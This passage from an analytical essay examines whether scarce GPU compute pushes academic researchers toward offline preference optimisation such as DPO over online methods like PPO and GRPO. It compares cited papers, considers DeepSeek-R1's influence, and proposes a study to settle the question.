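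*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, similarly argues that PPO's four models put heavy pressure on GPU memory, especially in open-source projects with few resources. It adds that PPO needs a lot of tuning, which is rarely feasible with large models. At the size the team worked with, 8 billion parameters per model, the 16-byte rule gives 288 GB for PPO and 144 GB for DPO.

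Limited resources led Dong and colleagues away from PPO, but they still trained online. They used iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers between rounds, because a fixed dataset can't cover all the answers a policy may learn to produce. They also replaced human judges with a trained preference model, since open-source groups usually can't afford to keep paying people for new comparisons.

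The most detailed cost estimate is for web searches, not GPUs. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project from Fudan University, Tencent and the University of Hong Kong, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web. In a trial run, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The team then trained the agent with only supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Across six benchmarks, it won three and lost three against an agent of similar size that was trained online.

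Zhou and colleagues list the search fees of their offline training as zero. That figure leaves out the searches behind the 33,000 training examples, which they collected by running agents on the live web. Other groups can now reuse those examples for free, which is an advantage of offline data. But $350 is not much for a Tencent-backed project, so the fee probably wasn't their only reason for training offline. They also mention unstable results and failures when many searches run at once.

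### How far to trust these reasons

Researchers usually explain their choice of method after making it, and they have an interest in making the choice look sensible. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the standard justification that PPO has to train a value model and is sensitive to its settings, while DPO is more stable and takes less computation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) also combine cost and stability in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. When the two reasons are given together, readers can't tell which mattered more.

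These statements aren't fully independent either. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) write in *DPO Meets PPO* that open-source groups often lack the resources to tune PPO well, which led researchers to look for alternatives. Wei Xiong co-wrote both this paper and *RLHF Workflow*. Yet Zhong and colleagues used PPO, because they saw little evidence that the alternatives alone could produce the best models. The two papers, both from 2024, therefore made the same argument about resources but chose different methods.

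The standard justification is also partly out of date because it compares DPO with PPO. GRPO and RLOO need only about a tenth more permanent memory than DPO, even with a reward model. The time it takes to generate answers is now a better argument against online training than the number of models.

In their paper's impact statement, Hwang and Kim, at the Korean university KAIST, write that their less resource-intensive updates may make training on long reasoning "more accessible to academic and resource-constrained groups". They clearly see resource requirements as a barrier, but they responded by reducing those requirements for online training. They don't estimate how many groups the requirements keep out.

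The evidence would be much stronger if a group had planned a PPO run, run out of memory and switched to DPO. Pan and colleagues describe no such attempt, and Dong and colleagues leave PPO-type methods for future work.

### Smaller experiments instead of offline ones

Other researchers short of compute kept the online method and made the experiment smaller. Shi and colleagues say that limited computing resources led them to use a model as small as GPT-2 Large. Their online runs took two to three hours on four A6000s, while their offline runs took up to 40 minutes on one. Online training therefore used at least 12 times as many GPU-hours, but the model was so small that this came to no more than 12 GPU-hours.

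*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also used PPO and cites limited compute as the reason for its small models and narrow range of tasks. With even less hardware, DPO experiments have to be scaled down too. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter model with DPO on a GPU from Google Colab, an online notebook service. It used LoRA to fit the model into memory and made one pass through the data instead of the planned two.

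| Work | Limit named | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Models to load, time and labour | DPO instead of PPO |
| Dong and colleagues | GPU memory, tuning, cost of human labels | Iterative DPO with a preference model as judge |
| Zhou and colleagues | Search fees, unstable results | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| Shi and colleagues | Computing resources | A smaller model, trained both ways |
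| *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* | Computing resources | PPO with smaller models and fewer tasks |
| *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* | GPU memory | DPO with LoRA and less training |

Researchers moved to fully offline training in only two of the six papers, and in neither did they give GPU memory as the only reason. Six papers can't establish how common each response is, but they do show that researchers short of GPUs have options other than going offline.

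### Other reasons to choose DPO

Academics may choose offline methods as much for their simplicity as for their lower hardware needs. DPO works much like supervised fine-tuning, so a student can adapt a script they already know. Dong and colleagues credit Zephyr, an open chat model from 2023, with popularising DPO through a detailed guide. PPO needs a generation engine, several models that work together and carefully chosen settings, and having more GPUs wouldn't make that software easier to understand.

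However, simplicity and compute are hard to separate, because finding good settings for an unstable method takes many runs. In the earlier example of a 21-run study, 12 runs were for tuning. A lab with plenty of GPUs can do all the tuning runs at once, while a lab with four GPUs may give up after the second failure and conclude that PPO is unstable.

Public preference data probably made DPO more popular too, since anyone could download Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and start training the same day. But the same comparisons can also train a reward model, and Dong and colleagues used public datasets to do that. Free data therefore helps explain why so many people study preferences, but is a weaker explanation for why some of them avoid PPO.

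Academic incentives may also have favored offline methods. DPO's loss fits on one line, and changing a term in it produces a new method, such as IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO. Testing a variant takes little compute, so a small lab can publish one. Li found that no variant clearly beat the original, which suggests that researchers kept proposing new losses more because they were easy to publish than because they improved on DPO.

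Researchers now write the same kind of paper about online methods. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists changes to GRPO, including to its clipping, normalisation, KL terms and prompt selection. They seem to write variants of whichever algorithm is popular, so this incentive alone can't explain a preference for offline training.

### Companies used DPO too

Several companies with thousands of GPUs also used DPO, which suggests that academics didn't choose it only because they lacked GPUs. The French company Mistral AI, which Xu and colleagues cite as an example of DPO's popularity, trained the chat version of its Mixtral model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO in 2023.

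Saving compute can appeal even to an organisation with a great deal of it. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta says it explored PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta had pretrained the largest of these models on up to 16,000 H100s. However, its DPO procedure was closer to iterative DPO than to a single offline run, because it collected new preference data in each of six rounds.

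Company researchers have also defended offline methods on scientific grounds. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, a paper from Amazon Web Services and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, give three reasons to keep studying them:

- Most evidence for online training comes from comparisons with DPO and closely related losses, so a better offline loss might close the gap.
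- Researchers can reuse a new offline loss in iterative or online training.
- Offline training is simpler, which helps with prototypes and where resources are limited.

Only the last reason mentions resources. The first two would still hold for a lab with unlimited GPUs.

Industry also uses DPO, so a large number of academic DPO papers is weak evidence that scarce compute pushes academics toward it. Some of those researchers would have chosen DPO anyway. Scarcity could still affect academics, because a method that saves a company some money might be the only one a small lab can afford.

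### DeepSeek-R1 as a natural experiment

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely with online reinforcement learning. Researchers quickly took up similar methods. Within months, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed attempts to replicate R1. By September 2025, according to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), most recent papers on training research agents used GRPO as their main algorithm.

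No study appears to have counted academic papers by training method before and after R1, so the size of the shift is unknown. The speed of the shift still helps to test its possible causes.

A sudden improvement in academic hardware is the least likely cause, because universities don't replace their clusters in a few weeks. Hao and colleagues found that most projects kept using one to eight GPUs from 2022 to 2024, even as work on large general-purpose models rose from 2% to 35% of accepted papers at eight conferences, so a topic can evidently grow fast without more GPUs per project.

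GRPO, which needs less compute and memory, explains more of the rapid growth, but it can't be the whole cause because DeepSeek had published it almost a year earlier. Software had also been improving, with vLLM available from 2023 and OpenRLHF from 2024. These advances made the growth possible but did not trigger it.

R1 also showed publicly that the method worked, so other groups could copy it knowing it could succeed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, DeepSeek first used GRPO after supervised fine-tuning on maths. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, it applied GRPO directly to a base model and used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. For R1, it added some example data at the start and further training stages.

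| Possible cause | Situation in January 2025 | Explains the sudden growth? |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs per lab | No sign of a sudden change | No |
| Cheaper algorithm | GRPO almost a year old | Partly |
| Better software | Gradual improvement since 2023 | Partly |
| Rewards from simple rules | R1-Zero showed that they could be enough | Yes |
| A famous success to follow | R1 had just appeared | Yes |

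*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) likewise attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. Many academics started online training without waiting for new hardware, which counts against the idea that too few GPUs had kept most of them from it before 2025. Some even took on reasoning training, which needs more compute because the answers are long.

But it is weaker evidence about online RLHF, because most of the new work used RLVR. Without a reward model or a KL penalty, GRPO needs less permanent memory than DPO. Researchers may have overcome the barrier to online training by choosing tasks that don't involve human preferences.

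### Small models, short answers and checkable rewards

Scarce compute could distort alignment research even if every academic trained online, because the compute a run needs depends on the size of the model and the length of its answers. In the Cantonese project, the long GRPO run on the smaller model took 39 times as many GPU-hours as the short one, partly because it allowed longer answers. A group with a small budget has a reason to choose something like the short run.

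Hwang and Kim's main experiments fit this pattern. Although the paper's title refers to RLHF, these experiments use maths problems with mostly short answers, and the two tests with learned reward models are in an appendix. The method includes an estimate of how uncertain the outcome still is, which was easier to derive for right-or-wrong rewards.

GPU memory doesn't explain this preference for checkable rewards well, because a frozen reward model uses little of it. Checkable rewards mainly save people's time. A program that checks answers needs no human comparisons, scores a given answer the same way every time and, if it is well written, leaves the policy little to exploit. With a learned reward, researchers also have to check whether higher scores still mean better answers.

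Some groups choose verifiable rewards for scientific reasons. Clay and colleagues restricted their study to RLVR, and would have done so even with more GPUs, because in a conversation the next state depends on what the user says, which makes exact analysis harder. They used a film quote as the target, so they could measure precisely how often the model produced it.

Industry also moved toward verifiable rewards. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reinforcement learning on language models was mainly used to fit them to human preferences until OpenAI's o1 showed its value for reasoning, and R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 followed. Academic interest in verifiable rewards may thus reflect the direction of the whole field more than a shortage of compute at universities.

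Scarce GPUs explain small models and short answers well, but they explain the neglect of human preferences less well. That neglect could still be the more serious problem for alignment. Someone who counted only online and offline papers would miss it and conclude that academics had caught up.

### If every lab had ten times the GPUs

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if every academic lab got ten times as many GPUs, so that a typical researcher could use 40 instead of four.

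| Main reason for using offline methods | Prediction with ten times the GPUs |
|---|---|
| Too few GPUs | Many groups switch to online RLHF, led by those that had the least hardware |
| Difficult software | Little change until labs hire engineers or the tools improve |
| Ready-made preference data | More runs on the same datasets |
| Easy publication | More new losses, tested on larger models |
| Fashion | Groups follow the latest success, whatever their hardware |

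If scarcity mainly limits the size of experiments, most labs with more compute would keep their methods and use larger models, longer answers and more seeds. This seems the most likely outcome. The 21-run comparison with long answers would take 12 days instead of 122, which would make careful online research far more practical for groups that already do it. Groups that use DPO because it is simple would have little reason to change.

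With more compute, some researchers would probably add online training and keep DPO. The open model Olmo 3 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and the Cantonese project used the same order.

### A study that could settle the question

No study seems to have classified papers by training method, affiliation and hardware together, but existing work covers each of them. Chen and colleagues recorded GPUs, type of institution and topic for thousands of language-processing papers. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) classified authors in the same field by whether they worked at companies or universities. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) has tables of methods, baselines, model sizes and datasets. A study of papers from 2022 to 2026 could combine these approaches.

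For each paper, the study would need to record:

- whether the policy wrote new answers during training, and how often
- whether the reward came from people, a learned model or a program
- the size of the model, the length of its answers and the number of runs
- the GPUs used and, separately, the GPUs the group could have used
- the authors' affiliations and the date of the work

A keyword search wouldn't be enough, because researchers use the same terms differently. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* calls its setting offline because its human comparisons are fixed, but its policy generates new answers during PPO. *RLHF Workflow* calls iterative DPO online. Hwang and Kim use "RLHF" for training that includes maths problems with no human feedback.

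To test whether scarce compute pushes academics toward offline methods, a study would need to know how many GPUs researchers had available, more than how many they used. Online training needs more GPUs, so papers about it will report more of them even if hardware had no influence on the choice of method. The study would also have to ask researchers about experiments they planned but never ran, since these don't appear in published papers.

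R1's release offers one useful comparison. Let $p$ be the share of a group's preference and reasoning papers that train online, and divide academic labs into those with few GPUs and those with many, based on their hardware before 2025. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \big(p^{\text{few}}_{\text{after}} - p^{\text{few}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(p^{\text{many}}_{\text{after}} - p^{\text{many}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

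If labs with few GPUs went from 5% to 25% online while better-equipped labs went from 20% to 40%, $\Delta$ would be zero, as expected if both groups were following a famous example. A negative $\Delta$ would suggest that hardware still held back the labs with few GPUs. A positive $\Delta$ would mean that methods that need less hardware had probably removed a barrier that affected those labs most. The calculation should treat learned and programmed rewards separately, because growth in maths research could otherwise hide a lack of growth in RLHF.

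An experiment with random allocation would be more convincing. Britain's open call for computing time already uses partial randomisation. Researchers could follow the successful and unsuccessful applicants for a year or two and see whether the unsuccessful ones switched to DPO, shrank the model, replaced human preferences with a program, found GPUs elsewhere or dropped the project.

One funding round would be too small for this study. It would need about 80 projects in each group to reliably detect a difference if 20% of one group and 40% of the other trained online. The latest British call could have funded at most 160 projects across all fields, if every award had been the minimum, and few would have involved RLHF. A funder could get an answer sooner by giving randomly chosen alignment groups credits for hosted training, because a short online study costs only a few hundred to a few thousand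 dollars.
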